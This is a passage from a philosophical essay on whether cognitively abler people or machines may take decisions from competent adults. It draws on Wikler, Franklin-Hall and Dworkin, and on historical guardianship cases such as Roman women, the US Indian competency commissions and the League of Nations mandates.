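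Normal adults can answer with a version of the sufficiency test. Ordinary life involves tasks of a certain difficulty, such as shopping, paying the rent and reading a simple contract, and anyone who can do them has enough intelligence to be left alone. A normal tenant can read a lease, even if a gifted one may read it in half the time. If a man with an intellectual disability can't understand the lease even with an explanation, the case for protecting him doesn't rest only on other people being cleverer.

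Wikler then argued that a society decides how hard its ordinary tasks are. Arneson, in *Is Moral Theory Perplexed by New Genetic Technology?*, credits him with first observing that whether a person counts as able or disabled depends on how his traits fit the schemes of cooperation around him. If lawmakers required contracts to be short, let people cancel them within a month and capped what anyone could lose by a mistake, some people who are now incompetent to sign a contract would become competent. If lawmakers allowed contracts that only gifted people understand, most adults would be incompetent to sign them. So the normal majority's answer to the gifted, that it is competent enough, holds only while ordinary tasks stay about as hard as they are now.

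In *Paternalism in the Age of Cognitive Enhancement* (2009), Wikler compares life on a farm with life in New York City. Suppose a man scores 65 and life on his family's farm requires 50. He knows the work, the shopkeeper runs an account for him, and a neighbour would warn him if a salesman were cheating him. In the city he has to compare phone contracts, appeal against a parking fine and tell his landlord's letters from a swindler's, and all this takes 80. He passes on the farm by 15 points and fails in the city by 15. (Studies that score young people against adults would miss a rise like this if the adults were struggling too.)

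Wikler's larger worry is about a sizeable population whose minds are enhanced as far above today's normal adults as those adults are above people whom the law now treats as incompetent. Courts and officials may stop incompetent adults from voting, making certain financial decisions or going where they like, and Wikler asks whether the enhanced could do the same to everyone else. Their lead is reason enough if competence is relative. On a threshold view the lead itself is irrelevant, but the enhanced might build a society that suits people like themselves, with mortgages and medical choices that only they can follow, and today's normal adults would then fall below the threshold. Wikler tentatively concludes that the enhanced could restrict everyone else, and that in some circumstances they might even have a duty to treat the rest paternalistically.

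Making life harder to manage affects the three tests differently. Suppose the man from the farm has a sister who scores 75 and an enhanced neighbour who scores 200, and that "much better" still means a lead of 20 points.

| Level that life requires | Would-be guardian of the man who scores 65 | Sufficiency test | Comparative test | Combined test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Sister, 75 | No authority | No authority | No authority |
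| 50 | Enhanced neighbour, 200 | No authority | Authority | No authority |
| 80 | Sister, 75 | Authority | No authority | No authority |
| 80 | Enhanced neighbour, 200 | Authority | Authority | Authority |

Under the comparative test, the neighbour has authority over the man from the start, however hard life is. Under the other two tests, the neighbour has none until the required level rises. At a level of 80, the sister can't run her own life either. Oddly, the sufficiency test alone doesn't rule her out as her brother's guardian, but the combined test does. The combined test still gives little protection against an enhanced majority, because that majority would both raise the required level and supply the abler guardians.

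Whether ordinary life is getting harder to manage is less certain than writers on the subject tend to assume. Eureka Street's *Puncturing Australia's cult of the mind* (2012) argues that online banking and shopping place a hidden burden of knowledge, memory and comprehension on users. It adds that more than half a million Australians live with an intellectual disability and that nearly 600,000 will probably have dementia by 2030. *What Should We Do With People Who Cannot or Do Not Want*, a paper on neurotechnology, suggests that advanced societies need more and more cognitive capacity while ageing leaves them with less. Both claims are plausible, but neither comes with a measure of how much ability daily life takes. Technology also makes some tasks easier. A phone can read a letter aloud, give directions and remind its owner about the rent. Nor is farm life simple for everyone, since a banker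 would struggle to keep a herd alive through the winter. Wikler's argument needs only the claim that the required level varies between places, and his comparison establishes that.

When life becomes harder to manage, a person need not lose authority over every decision. *Competence, paternalism, and public policy for mentally retarded people* questions the legal tradition of treating competence as all or nothing, and argues that laws on limited competence and limited guardianship can give people more freedom without taking away protection they need. Under such laws, the man from the farm might need someone else to choose his pension but still decide where to live, whom to see and what work to do. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* similarly treats capacity one decision at a time. He would lose authority only over the decisions that had become too hard for him, though these could be most of his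 decisions in a society built for people who score 200.

### Who chooses how hard life is

The philosopher Allen Buchanan turned Wikler's observation into a question of justice in his 1996 essay *Choosing Who Will Be Disabled*. He returned to it in *From Chance to Choice* (2000), which he wrote with Dan Brock, Norman Daniels and Wikler. In the book, they ask how a society should choose its dominant cooperative scheme, meaning the requirements for participating fully in the market economy, government, education and similar large institutions. Every scheme includes some people and may exclude others, and a society can deliberately change its scheme.

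Two interests conflict in that choice. People with fewer abilities have an interest in being able to take part, because taking part gives them the standing of equals. But everyone also has what the book calls a maximizing interest, an interest in the most productive and rewarding scheme in which they can participate effectively. Bridge players, for example, would lose something if they always had to play Go Fish so that everyone could join in. The simpler scheme is better for the man from the farm, but a more complicated one may be better for his sister's cleverer friends.

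Arneson complains that the book doesn't weigh the two interests against each other. He would weigh them by the priority view, on which a gain in someone's well-being matters more the bigger it is and the worse off that person would otherwise be. Suppose a society has 1,000 members, of whom 900 score above 80 and 100 score between 50 and 80. In a simple scheme that requires 50, everyone has 10 units of well-being. In a complex scheme that requires 80, the 900 have 14 units each, and the 100, who have become wards, have 8 each. Moving from the simple scheme to the complex one gives the 900 a total gain of 3,600 units and the 100 a total loss of 200. The two schemes would be equally good if a unit lost by the 100 counted 18 times as much as a unit gained by the 900. Arneson doesn't say how much extra weight the worse off should get, but he wants something between the extremes, and the complex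 scheme would be better on many such weightings.

The 900 could also make up the losses by each giving up less than a quarter of a unit, which would bring the other 100 back to 10. The 100 would then be as well off as before, but they would still be wards, with somebody else deciding how they live. Arneson takes well-being to mean access to the full range of important goods, so he could count lost independence as a heavy loss and put the wards well below 8. But a large enough gain to other people could still outweigh that loss. Someone who thinks adults have a right to run their own lives will say that this calculation leaves out that right.

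*From Chance to Choice* tentatively suggests a rule that does more for the people at the bottom. It would first bring as many people as possible up to a good enough level of participation, and only then give more weight to productivity. Arneson objects that bringing some people up to the level, or even slightly nearer to it, might take vast resources that would do far more good elsewhere. He also denies that any level is special, since well-being runs in a continuum "from hell to heaven", and it is always better to be closer to heaven. The first objection is strong against any rule of absolute priority. The second applies better to distributing benefits than to authority, because well-being comes in degrees, but the question of whether someone else may overrule a person on a given matter needs a yes or no answer.

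Arneson also doubts that societies ever face a single choice of scheme. They make many small decisions, and inclusion may be justified in one and not in another. He thinks, for instance, that it might be right to use regulation and taxes to create paid jobs for people with severe intellectual disabilities, but not to gear political debate to their level of comprehension if doing so made democratic decisions worse. Enhanced people who reasoned this way could find jobs for ordinary adults and still leave them out of politics.

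Douglas (2015), in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, lists exclusion from complex institutions as one of five ways in which enhancing some people might harm others. He says most people believe that normal adults may set up political arrangements much too complex for children and some cognitively disabled adults to take part in effectively, and may exclude children from some of them altogether. If so, beings who could coordinate in far more sophisticated ways than humans might be entitled to replace human institutions with their own, even though ordinary people could no longer take part effectively. Their arrival would make it permissible to harm ordinary people in a way that was not permissible before, and Douglas thinks that change might itself count as a harm.

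The comparison with children is uncomfortable because few adults have wondered whether they were entitled to make parliaments and tax codes too complex for a seven-year-old. But Douglas is writing about exclusion from politics, which is different from guardianship, since many adults who couldn't explain how a bill becomes law run their own lives well. The two are still connected because political decisions determine how complicated contracts, benefits and hospitals will be. If ordinary adults were excluded, only people who could manage that complexity would decide how much of it there should be.

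### What the people who raise the level owe

Gentzel (2023) defends a Liberal Argument to Protect Cognitive "Normals" against Wikler's conclusion. According to this argument, classical liberalism allows competent people to restrict the liberties of incompetent people for their own good, but does not allow enhanced people to do the same to normal people. Normal adults are already competent, and being less competent than someone else does not make them incompetent.

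That refutes the relative view, but Wikler can accept it and still say that the required level has risen, so that people who were competent no longer are. A liberal needs a threshold that doesn't rise when life gets harder. Mill offers one, the ability to respond to argument. The man from the farm can listen to reasons and act on them just as well in New York as he could at home, so on Mill's threshold he is as free in the city as on the farm, even if he manages badly there. Some free adults will therefore be unable to cope. Mill would have let them fail, after plenty of advice, and a more generous liberal would pay for help.

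Bromwich and Millum's threshold lies between Mill's and Wikler's, because it requires a person to understand the facts relevant to a decision. As those facts become more complicated, fewer people understand them, so the threshold rises for complicated decisions and stays the same for simple ones.

Another reply is that people who make life harder for others don't gain a right to take charge of them. Suppose a mother hid her daughter's glasses and then said that someone had to handle the daughter's post because she couldn't read it. The daughter's need would be real, but her mother should meet it by giving the glasses back. Similarly, if an enhanced majority chose institutions that ordinary people couldn't use, it would have created their need for help, and it could hardly cite that need as a reason to govern them without first trying to remove it.

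In practice this might mean keeping the older, simpler method alongside the new one. A bank that closes its branches could keep a counter in the post office or a staffed telephone line. Where that isn't possible, it might mean standard contracts with safe terms, free advisers, or a limit on what a customer can lose by pressing the wrong button. Each of these lowers the required level of competence for the people who need it and leaves the complicated option open to everyone else.

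The comparison with the glasses is unfair to the majority in some respects. The mother gains nothing that could justify hiding them. Buchanan, however, expects some enhancements to raise productivity very broadly and so create the potential for large increases in human well-being, according to Jefferson, Douglas and colleagues in *Enhancement and Civic Virtue*. Ordinary people might get cheaper goods and better medicine from a society they couldn't fully follow. Making life harder for others is also not always a wrong that calls for repair. In an example of Douglas's, a student, Jane, can't afford the latest textbook and takes drugs that improve her thinking. Her classmates lose part of their lead, but the lead was probably unfair, and she may have had no reason to spare them that loss. Often nobody in particular has raised the required level, as when a thousand firms each move one form online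 and a man who could manage any one of the forms can't manage them all.

These points affect how much the majority owes and who should pay, but they do little to restore its claim to authority. If the man from the farm has received his share of the cheaper medicine, he has been treated well as a customer, but it is still unclear why anyone should choose his job for him.

The majority might offer him enhancement instead, which would take him from 65 to 80. Douglas notes that when some people enhance themselves, others may have to follow to keep up, and that this pressure might amount to soft coercion. Governments might also make enhancement compulsory, as they did with primary education, partly because they believed it would make people more productive. If he refused enhancement while the level was still 50, he would be competent to do so. If the level then rose and the majority made him a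 ward, it would be penalising him for a decision it had agreed was his to make.

### Support in place of a guardian

Disability campaigners have developed the idea of help without authority further than anyone else. Article 12 of the United Nations' 2006 *Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* recognises that disabled people have the same legal capacity as everyone else, and requires governments to give them access to the support they may need in using it. Legal capacity includes the power to make decisions that the law will recognise, such as signing a lease. In a 2014 general comment, the committee that monitors the convention concluded that poor decision-making ability can never justify taking this capacity away. It called on governments to abolish systems in which someone else decides for a disabled person, and to replace them with supported decision-making, in which others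 help the person decide for herself.

A supporter might explain a letter in simple words, go along to the bank, set out the options or convey what someone means when she has trouble speaking. In British Columbia, an adult who is incapable of making an ordinary contract can still appoint a representative to help with everyday decisions, or to make them. The signs of capacity the province's law lists include whether the adult can express approval or disapproval of other people and whether she trusts the person she is appointing. That is a much lower requirement than understanding a bank statement. The man who scores 65 in a city that requires 80 could meet it easily, and a good supporter might then make up the missing 15 points by explaining things to him. If so, nobody needs authority over him, even if the purpose of guardians is to make up for what their wards lack.

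On the committee's reading, there is no competence threshold for an enhanced majority to raise. As life became harder to manage, disabled and unenhanced people would be entitled to more support and would still make their own decisions.

The reading has many critics, including some doctors. Freeman and colleagues (2015), in *Reversing hard won victories in the name of human rights*, warned that it could harm people with severe mental illness, who may refuse treatment while they are too ill to understand that they need it. Another worry is about people who have no view to support. If a woman with profound dementia cannot grasp that she has a choice between two operations, her supporter has to choose. The committee tells supporters to follow the best interpretation of her will and preferences, which is a good guide if she used to talk about such things. But if someone has never been able to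 form a view on the matter, the supporter is in effect a guardian, and may not have to answer for the decision. Some critics conclude that an openly appointed surrogate can show such a person more respect, since a surrogate doesn't attribute to her a decision she never made.

Schöne-Seifert made a similar complaint about hidden paternalism in thresholds that rise with the stakes. The danger of support is greatest when the supporter is much more able than the person supported. Explaining a phone contract to a man who is 15 points short is ordinary help. If the contract required a score of 500, an explanation he could follow would have to leave out nearly everything, and whoever decided what to leave out would largely decide what he signed. The man would keep his legal capacity, so he could still refuse to sign or find another supporter. But Himma's concession also applies here, since someone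 who cannot evaluate advice may have no sensible choice except to follow it.

### Driving beside a safer machine

Driving already has an official threshold, and machines are now putting pressure on it. In Great Britain a learner passes the practical test if she makes no serious or dangerous faults and no more than fifteen minor ones. The examiner doesn't compare her driving with her instructor's or her mother's. Anyone who drives safely enough gets the same licence as a racing driver.

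Sparrow and Howard (2017), in *When human beings are like drunk robots*, argued that nobody should put driverless cars on the road while they are more dangerous than human drivers. They also argued that once the cars are much safer, the law should forbid human driving for the same reason it forbids drunk driving. A sober human driver would then compare with the machines roughly as a drunk driver now compares with a sober one.

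The safety gap between human drivers and driverless cars is already wide on some roads. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars have roughly 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would, which makes the human rate about five times as high. NHTSA, the American road safety agency, estimates that a driver at the usual legal limit for alcohol is about four times as likely to crash as a sober driver. The two ratios cover different kinds of crash, but they make Sparrow and Howard's analogy look less far-fetched than it did in 2017.

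The figure doesn't yet support a ban on all human driving. It describes human drivers as a group, including drunk and reckless ones, and a careful driver may be much closer to the machine in safety. It also covers only the places where Waymo operates, and most of its driverless miles have been on city streets. If the machines became that much safer everywhere and human driving were banned, a woman who passed her test at 18 and drives as well as she ever did would lose her licence because something else drives better. In a sense, that would be an application of the comparative test.

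Comparing human drivers with the machine is legitimate because other people bear much of the risk. A pedestrian has not agreed to be hit by a tired driver. People accept some danger from one another's driving because everybody needs to get about and there used to be no safer way to do it by car. Once there is a safer way, the extra crashes happen only because some people are still allowed to drive, and the pedestrian can reasonably ask why he should bear that risk. So what counts as safe enough depends partly on the alternatives, and a better machine can raise the required level for every human driver. When the daughter chooses between college and a job, however, most of the danger falls on her, and she can accept it for herself.

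A ban on human driving would also leave her much freer than a guardian would. The car would handle the braking, but she would still choose where to go, and nobody would judge whether the trip was good for her. She would lose one activity, which some people love, and keep control over the rest of her life.

The argument from risk to others could still apply widely. Surgeons, pilots and jurors also hold power over people who may suffer from their mistakes, and a society might replace each of them with a machine that made fewer. Raising children is a harder case because it puts someone else at risk but is also a large part of many people's own lives. A would-be guardian could also describe almost any private failure as a harm to the public, as when a man's bad diet adds to other people's taxes. Such claims need checking against how much of the harm falls on others. On a private track where only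 the driver could be hurt, Waymo's figures might give her good reason to let the machine drive, but forcing her to do so for that reason would be paternalism.

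## Whether minority can be justified if it never ends

Unlike a ban on driving, minority takes nearly every important decision from a person at once. The daughter's parents had that much power over her when she was fifteen, and hardly anyone thought they wronged her by using it. But she knew when it would end. If they had told her it would last until she died, the same rules about school and money would have looked very different, even if each had been just as good for her.

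### Minority as preparation

Franklin-Hall thinks a teenager's minority is justified partly because it ends. He argues that many people between about fourteen and eighteen already have the competence that societies ask of adults, at least for decisions they can make calmly. Yet their elders still decide where they live, limit the work they may do and the contracts they may sign, and press them to stay at school. A lack of competence can't be the reason a sensible girl of sixteen may not run her own life if a careless man of forty may run his.

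Like Godwin, he rejects the reply that age is a convenient sign of competence. He says that liberals would never let a government restrict basic liberties by race, sex or class on the basis of such a weak correlation, and that parents know their own children anyway.

A conflict he calls the Dilemma of Liberal Education keeps him from concluding that sixteen-year-olds should go free. Liberals keep the threshold for adults low so that nearly everyone counts as an equal. But parents and teachers want much more for a child than the minimum. They want her to examine the beliefs she grew up with, to stick at difficult things, and to have a wide choice of careers. Most of this comes after she has reached the minimum, and she could hardly learn some of it before then. Suppose a girl reaches 50 on the invented scale at fifteen, and her school hopes to bring her to 70. Under the sufficiency test, the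 school loses its authority over her at fifteen. If the threshold were 70, the school could carry on, but the adult daughter, who scores 60, would become a ward again, along with many other adults.

Franklin-Hall responds to this problem by distinguishing control over single choices from authorship of a life. A man with a happy family and a good career is leading his own life, even if advertisers manipulate him every day and he spends hours feeding a caffeine habit. The life is his because he settled its larger features, such as his work, his family, his principles and how much risk he takes. To respect someone's authority over her life, others must leave her an adequate range of these larger choices, but not every option.

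Minority limits a sixteen-year-old's individual choices all the time. But because she has not yet taken up adult work or started a family, it delays her authorship of her life without interrupting a life she has already built. It also prepares her for what comes later. And everyone knows she will automatically gain full authority in a few years, so the people who restrict her are not denying that her life is her own. Franklin-Hall thinks this is why teenagers chafe at rules but don't usually find them degrading.

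A student's release from educational authority depends on a date, and she doesn't have to reach the school's target first. That authority is, in his words, "bounded by a period of time, not a developmental outcome". A young woman who leaves school having learned far less than her teachers hoped is still released, provided she has the minimal competence of an adult. A mother may also be stricter with her sixteen-year-old than with her twenty-two-year-old, even while admitting that the younger one is more mature.

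Societies can choose when minority ends, but only within limits. People need enough time afterward to have children and to decide the order in which they do things. It also seems unfair to draft them into the army before they can vote. A competent teenager who is unlikely to live long should be treated as an adult sooner, because she is not at the beginning of her life in the way her classmates are.

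None of this can justify a minority that never ends. A permanent ward has no later period of authority to prepare for, and nobody can reassure her that her turn will come. A woman placed under a guardian at forty would also lose control of the job and marriage she had built her life around, the kind of interruption Franklin-Hall finds hardest to justify. Permanent guardianship from birth would not interrupt a life of this kind, but the ward could never look forward to having one.

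A guardian might promise to release people once they had caught up. If the capability gap will never close, the guardian will never have to release anyone. If it might close, the promise still makes freedom depend on catching up, which Franklin-Hall doesn't require even of a sixteen-year-old.

Franklin-Hall does leave room for a very long minority. He writes that for "a race of Methuselahs" the apprenticeship might well last one or two hundred years. Eighteen years out of eighty is the same share of a life as 225 out of a thousand, so a superintelligence that greatly lengthened human life could argue for a much later age of majority. But Franklin-Hall warns against assuming that a proportional extension would do people any good. The minority would still have to end on a known date, and it couldn't cover people who had already begun their adult lives.

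Franklin-Hall's theory has trouble with decisions that can't wait. *Overriding Adolescent Refusals of Treatment* (Skelton, Forsberg and Black 2021) applies it to the English rule behind *Re W*, under which a competent sixteen-year-old's consent to treatment is enough, but a parent or a court can override her refusal. The theory seems to support this rule, because her values may still be provisional and she will be able to decide for herself later. But suppose she is a haemophiliac with firm religious convictions who refuses blood transfusions again and again. It would be little comfort to her that the doctors were delaying a life led by her own values rather than interrupting one, and if she were already a devoted missionary for her faith, they would be interrupting one.

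Franklin-Hall can answer part of this, because he gives people rights of conscience as soon as they can hold convictions. For example, he would not let anyone force an abortion on a teenager who objected to it. But those rights protect her because of what she believes, not because of her stage of life.

Skelton and colleagues also suspect that stage of life only stands in for things that matter directly, such as whether a person's values are settled, how serious the consequences are, and whether the restriction is temporary. They prefer to argue from well-being. They suggest that what is good for an adult depends largely on what she values, that this is much less true of a small child, and that adolescents fall somewhere in between. This account deals better with the missionary, whose values have settled early, but it protects adults less securely. A guardian who understood the daughter's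 values perfectly might promote them better than she could, and then her well-being would count in favour of keeping the guardian in charge. Franklin-Hall's account avoids this weakness because it doesn't make an adult's authority over her life depend on how well she uses it.

Another difficulty is that some people die at seventeen, so their minority is permanent, though nobody intended it to be. Franklin-Hall could reply that respect depends on what everyone could reasonably expect at the time. That seems right, but it means that an honest expectation of freedom can justify a minority even when the freedom never comes, so the justification depends heavily on the guardian's honesty.

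### What the child will come to welcome

In his 1972 essay, Dworkin links a child's minority to her future differently. He calls parental paternalism "a wager by the parent" that the child will later recognise the wisdom of the restrictions, so her later approval counts rather than her present wishes. For example, a father who takes his screaming six-year-old to have a tooth filled is betting that she will one day be glad he did.

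Dworkin requires more than later approval. He begins with the abilities that children lack, such as the ability to put off a pleasure for long, and uses the wager to limit what parents may do in response. Without that starting point, the argument would justify far too much. If the daughter leaves college, she may well say to her mother at thirty, "I wish you had stopped me." Plenty of adults say this to their parents, but few mean that their parents should have had the legal power to stop them.

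Some philosophers have made exactly this extension. Adults can be ignorant, irrational and weak-willed too, they argue, so forcing an adult to do the sensible thing only carries out what she would want if she were fully rational, and doesn't really interfere with her. Dworkin sees no gain in disguising an interference in this way. For adults he looks to other kinds of consent. Odysseus ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and to ignore whatever he said while the Sirens sang. In the same spirit, Dworkin thinks, rational people might take out "social insurance policies" against a few kinds of decision, mainly dangerous ones that are hard to reverse. Since this comes close to signing a blank cheque, he would put a heavy burden of proof on the authorities and make them use the least restrictive method, even an expensive one. He thought it better for ten people to ruin themselves than for one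 to lose her liberty unjustly. (In another printing of the essay the number is two.)

The wager depends on minority ending as much as Franklin-Hall's argument does. A grown daughter's approval of how her parents raised her means something because she is free to condemn them instead. A permanent ward never gains that freedom, so if she says at fifty that she is glad of her guardian's rule, her approval means less, because her guardian has had fifty years to bring her round to it.

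The philosopher Mark Schroeder also describes parents as placing a bet, and his examples make this problem more vivid. In *Treating like a child* (2020), he argues that parents may act paternalistically because they are committed to a long relationship in which they help to form the person whose choices are at stake. His seven-year-old daughter asked him to write a book with her when he was already busy with others. He kept her at it by letting her stay up late and putting some pressure on her, and soon her passing fancy had become an ambition of her own and she was pressuring him. Tiger Woods's father may have won a much bigger bet of this kind when he introduced his son to golf before the age of two, though Schroeder suspects that a thousand other golfing fathers have lost it.

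On Schroeder's account, no threshold separates children from adults. Parents' permission to interfere shrinks as the relationship changes. This explains why a grandmother may do things that a stranger may not, but it doesn't guarantee that the permission will ever run out. A guardian who brought people up from birth, stayed with them for life and shaped what they wanted might win nearly every bet. Schroeder notes a milder version of this danger, in which parents can groom children to be happy with their place in a society ranked by race, gender and class. He regards this as open to objection even where it doesn't interfere with the children's autonomy. A permanent guardian could do the same to adults, and the more skilfully it shaped them, the less their contentment would count as evidence that its authority was justified.

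If adults agreed in advance to a permanent guardian, their agreement would resemble the contract that Mill refused to enforce, in which a person sells himself into slavery. It would be less like Odysseus's order to be tied to the mast, which lapsed once the ship had passed the Sirens. Dworkin thinks the main reason for refusing to enforce the slavery contract is to preserve the person's freedom to make later choices. That reason applies however kind the master is. If the daughter could cancel the agreement whenever she liked, the objection would disappear, but she would still be in charge, and the guardian would be only a very good adviser.

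### Adults who never reach the threshold

Some people remain under a guardian for life, and this isn't always wrong. For example, a woman of thirty with a profound intellectual disability cannot tell when traffic is dangerous or when she is ill, and her brother decides where she lives and what treatment she has. Neither of the defences that work for parents is available to him, because he is not preparing her to take over and she will probably never look back and approve of his decisions.

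In *Disabling Intervention*, McDonough and Taylor (2021) complain that philosophers have built their defences of paternalism around children who will grow into competent adults. Gina Schouten, for example, wants education to help children become people whom it would be insulting to treat paternalistically. On such accounts, people with intellectual disabilities look like "unfinished" adults, and others go on governing them by default.

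The assumption can also be self-fulfilling. According to McDonough and Taylor, schools often plan for a disabled pupil to have a guardian after she leaves, and give her little or no sex education and no lessons in citizenship. A pupil who might have learned to make some of these decisions therefore never gets the chance. McDonough and Taylor accept some paternalism in her education, but they want teachers to develop the ways of reasoning and communicating that she has.

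Franklin-Hall also argues against treating an adult with a "mental age" of thirteen as though she were thirteen. Such an adult is in the middle of her life, so other people should be very reluctant to overrule her, and should arrange help that lets her direct her own life as far as she can. Supported decision-making has the same aim. A guardian is justified only for decisions she cannot make even with that help.

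Need justifies making decisions for someone who can't make them herself. If a woman can't decide about her medicine, somebody else has to, or she will come to harm. That justification lasts as long as the need does, which may be all her life. A minority is therefore not unjust merely because it is permanent, but it has to be justified by the ward's present need rather than by appeal to her future.

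Whether that defence also covers competent people with a far abler guardian depends on what creates the need for a guardian. A comparison with animals helps here, though such comparisons have an ugly history. In *Radical Cognitive Limitation*, McMahan discusses human beings whose mental capacities and potential are no higher than a chimpanzee's, and asks why people regard them as disabled but not the chimpanzee. One answer he considers is that their low cognitive ability makes them dependent on others for survival, while animals are adapted to survive with the abilities they have. The philosopher Eva Kittay doubts that one can say with certainty that anyone's capacities and potential are so limited. McMahan also questions whether such people have the same moral status as others, which many people find offensive, but the point about need doesn't depend on that view.

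McMahan then suggests a principle of equality for individuals with very different capacities, under which each should do about as well as the others relative to what is possible for him or her. He notes that for animals this seems mainly to require leaving them alone.

The woman's need for a guardian can't come from the size of the gap between her understanding and her brother's. The gap between a fox and a human being is much larger, yet a fox needs no guardian as long as it has woods to hunt in. The brother's authority doesn't grow with his ability either. He has to be good enough at looking after her, but being a genius would give him no more right to decide for her, and no right to keep doing so if she learned to manage.

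So her guardianship doesn't support guardianship over competent adults who merely live alongside something more capable. Like the fox, they can manage on their own, which is the similarity that matters here. Some philosophers think people should help wild animals more than they now do, and a fox might live longer in a good zoo, just as the daughter might live much better under a wise guardian. But that is an argument from benefit, and the brother's guardianship doesn't depend on one, because the woman can't do without him.

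### Roman women and their guardians

In most historical cases of adult minority, the wards could manage perfectly well, and people with something to gain from the arrangement decided otherwise.

Roman law kept free women under guardians even as adults. Gaius explains in his *Institutes*, a second-century textbook, that a father could use his will to appoint a guardian for a son below puberty or for a daughter of any age, even a married one. The daughter still had a guardian after she grew up, though her brother no longer did. Earlier lawyers had justified this by saying that women were scatterbrained. Gaius thought the argument "specious rather than true". He observed that grown women managed their own affairs and that in some transactions their guardians approved only as a formality, often because a magistrate forced them to.

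The exemptions also had little to do with ability. The emperor Augustus wanted more births, so he released from guardianship any freeborn woman who had borne three children and any freed slave who had borne four. In 263 an Egyptian woman called Aurelia Thaisous wrote to the governor to claim this privilege, and added that she could read and write with ease. She evidently thought her literacy should count, but only the number of children mattered legally. A woman needed her guardian's consent to sell slaves, working animals or land in Italy, but not to sell land in the provinces. After 212, when nearly all free inhabitants of the empire became citizens, a woman in Egypt could therefore sell her farm on her own but needed her guardian's consent to transfer a donkey properly.

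Most guardians who kept real power were men who had freed their female slaves. Such a man would inherit if the woman died without a will, and as her guardian he could refuse to let her make one. Roman lawyers admitted that the rule protected his interests. Guardianship of women survived for about a century and a half after Gaius dismissed the reason for it and probably disappeared between 320 and 325, under Constantine.

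### The competency commissions

The United States government later tried to assess adults one at a time. Under the Dawes Act of 1887, it divided Native American reservations into individual plots and held each in trust for twenty-five years. The owner then received a fee patent, a deed that released him from federal guardianship, made the land taxable, and let him mortgage or sell it. The Burke Act of 1906 let the Secretary of the Interior issue the patent early to any owner he considered competent to manage his own affairs.

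From 1915 the government sent competency commissions around the reservations to find such people. According to McDonnell (1981), *Competency Commissions and Indian Land Policy, 1913-1920*, the commissions judged people mainly by whether they could read and support themselves. One commissioner, John Wise, spent fifteen to thirty minutes on an ordinary case and occasionally heard more than twenty in a day. Another, O. M. McPherson, reported that the Kiowa were only just emerging from the "blanket state" and noted how many of the men wore long hair and ear ornaments.

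Franklin Lane, the Secretary of the Interior, told McPherson to list competent people even if they had not applied for a patent, because these were "the very ones we should be sure to get". Rush Roberts, a Pawnee chief, told a commission through an interpreter that he couldn't read, write or speak English and didn't want a patent, but he got one anyway. The government handed over the patents at ceremonies where each new citizen shot an arrow to mark the end of his Indian life, put his hands on a plough, and received a purse to remind him to save. Before the first ceremony, in South Dakota in May 1916, Lane had to remove twenty-five people from the list because he found that they had already agreed to sell their land.

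McMillen (2025) reports in *I Didn't Know That a Patent Was a Dangerous Thing* that the government issued more than 32,000 fee patents between 1906 and 1920, covering 4.2 million acres, and forced about 10,000 of them on people who had not consented. Officials had good warning that patent holders would lose their land, since by 1908 the Indian Office had found that 60% of those with new patents already had. McMillen puts the loss at 95% on the Omaha reservation, where an early commission had sympathised with white neighbours who wanted land.

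Being declared competent was a disaster for many of these people. A Kiowa woman named Tsomah said in 1928, "I didn't want to be turned loose by the Government." She had no money for the taxes that came with the patent, so she had to sell her land. Others mortgaged their land to pay the tax and then lost it to the lender.

A finding of incompetence could also lead to the loss of land. Under a 1908 law, the Secretary could sell a dead owner's land if he considered the heirs incompetent. The Indian Land Tenure Foundation's *Land Tenure History* puts the total loss under this and related laws at 27 million acres.

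Some of the harm came from false findings, as with Roberts. But an accurate finding could also have ruined a good farmer who was short of cash, because the government ended his land's tax exemption when it gave up its authority over him. It could have done the second without the first. Leaders of the Nez Perce objected in 1931 that the exemption was a property right, which their people had received in exchange for their lands and independence. If so, the government owed it to them whether or not they were competent, even after its authority over them ended.

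The standard also changed with policy. The Indian Office approved about 96% of applications for patents in 1908 and, after seeing how many owners were losing their land, about 58% in 1909. Applicants could hardly have become that much less competent in a year. One agent argued in 1912 that applying was itself a sign of incompetence, because an owner could use trust land in all the same ways without paying tax on it. He had a point, but his reasoning would have disqualified everyone who applied.

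Some of the pressure was against release. In 1920 members of a congressional committee warned Wise that the Indian Office faced the charge of keeping competent people as wards so that it could stay in operation. White settlers and land dealers, on the other hand, gained when owners became free to sell. Neither motive had anything to do with whether a particular farmer could manage his affairs.

Three members of the Coeur d'Alene tribe, Philip Wildshoe, Morris Antelope and Anasta Smo, refused their patents from 1916 onwards and wouldn't pay the taxes. In 1923 an appeals court largely agreed that the government couldn't end their tax exemption without their consent. But according to McMillen, the Indian Office then treated anyone who had accepted a patent and mortgaged or sold the land as having consented, so the people who had done as they were told got the least help.

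### Peoples "not yet able to stand by themselves"

After the First World War, the victors applied the language of guardianship to whole populations. In Article 22 of the Covenant of the League of Nations, drafted in 1919, they placed former German colonies and Ottoman provinces under the "tutelage" of "advanced nations", on the grounds that the inhabitants were not yet able to stand by themselves in the "strenuous conditions of the modern world". As in Wikler's city, the would-be guardians had done much to create the conditions they said were too hard for their wards.

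The words "not yet" in Article 22 of the League of Nations Covenant implied that the tutelage would end, but the article set no date. Tutelage of some former Ottoman provinces was to last until they could stand alone, and their wishes were to be a principal consideration in choosing the governing power. An American commission toured Syria in 1919 and found strong opposition to French rule, but France still got Syria. For South West Africa and several Pacific islands, the article did not mention standing alone. South Africa held South West Africa until 1990, when the territory became independent as Namibia.

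In December 1960 the United Nations General Assembly took the opposite position in Resolution 1514, which declared that a lack of political, economic, social or educational preparedness "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence". The resolution passed by 89 votes to none, with nine abstentions that included Britain, France and the United States. The word "pretext" suggests that the delegates doubted the colonial powers' honesty, but "never" extends the rule to countries that really are poorly prepared.

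When the Congo became independent from Belgium in June 1960, it had, by most counts, fewer than thirty university graduates. Belgium had governed the country for half a century and had decided how many Congolese went to university. The army mutinied within days of independence. A defender of tutelage could cite the chaos that followed as evidence that the country was not ready, but a guardian who controls the ward's education can keep her unready for as long as it likes. McDonough and Taylor fear that schools do much the same with disabled pupils.

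The resolution rejects the idea that an abler government may rule a people until it judges them ready. It doesn't imply that no individual ever needs a guardian, because it concerns peoples rather than individuals. The adults of a colony already ran farms, businesses and families, and the dispute was about who should run the state.

### If the judge were unbiased

Most of the judges in these cases stood to gain from their findings, or answered to people who did. They also relied on weak evidence of whether someone could manage, such as sex or hair length. That is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims authority over adults because of their supposed incompetence, especially when that person also chooses the standard.

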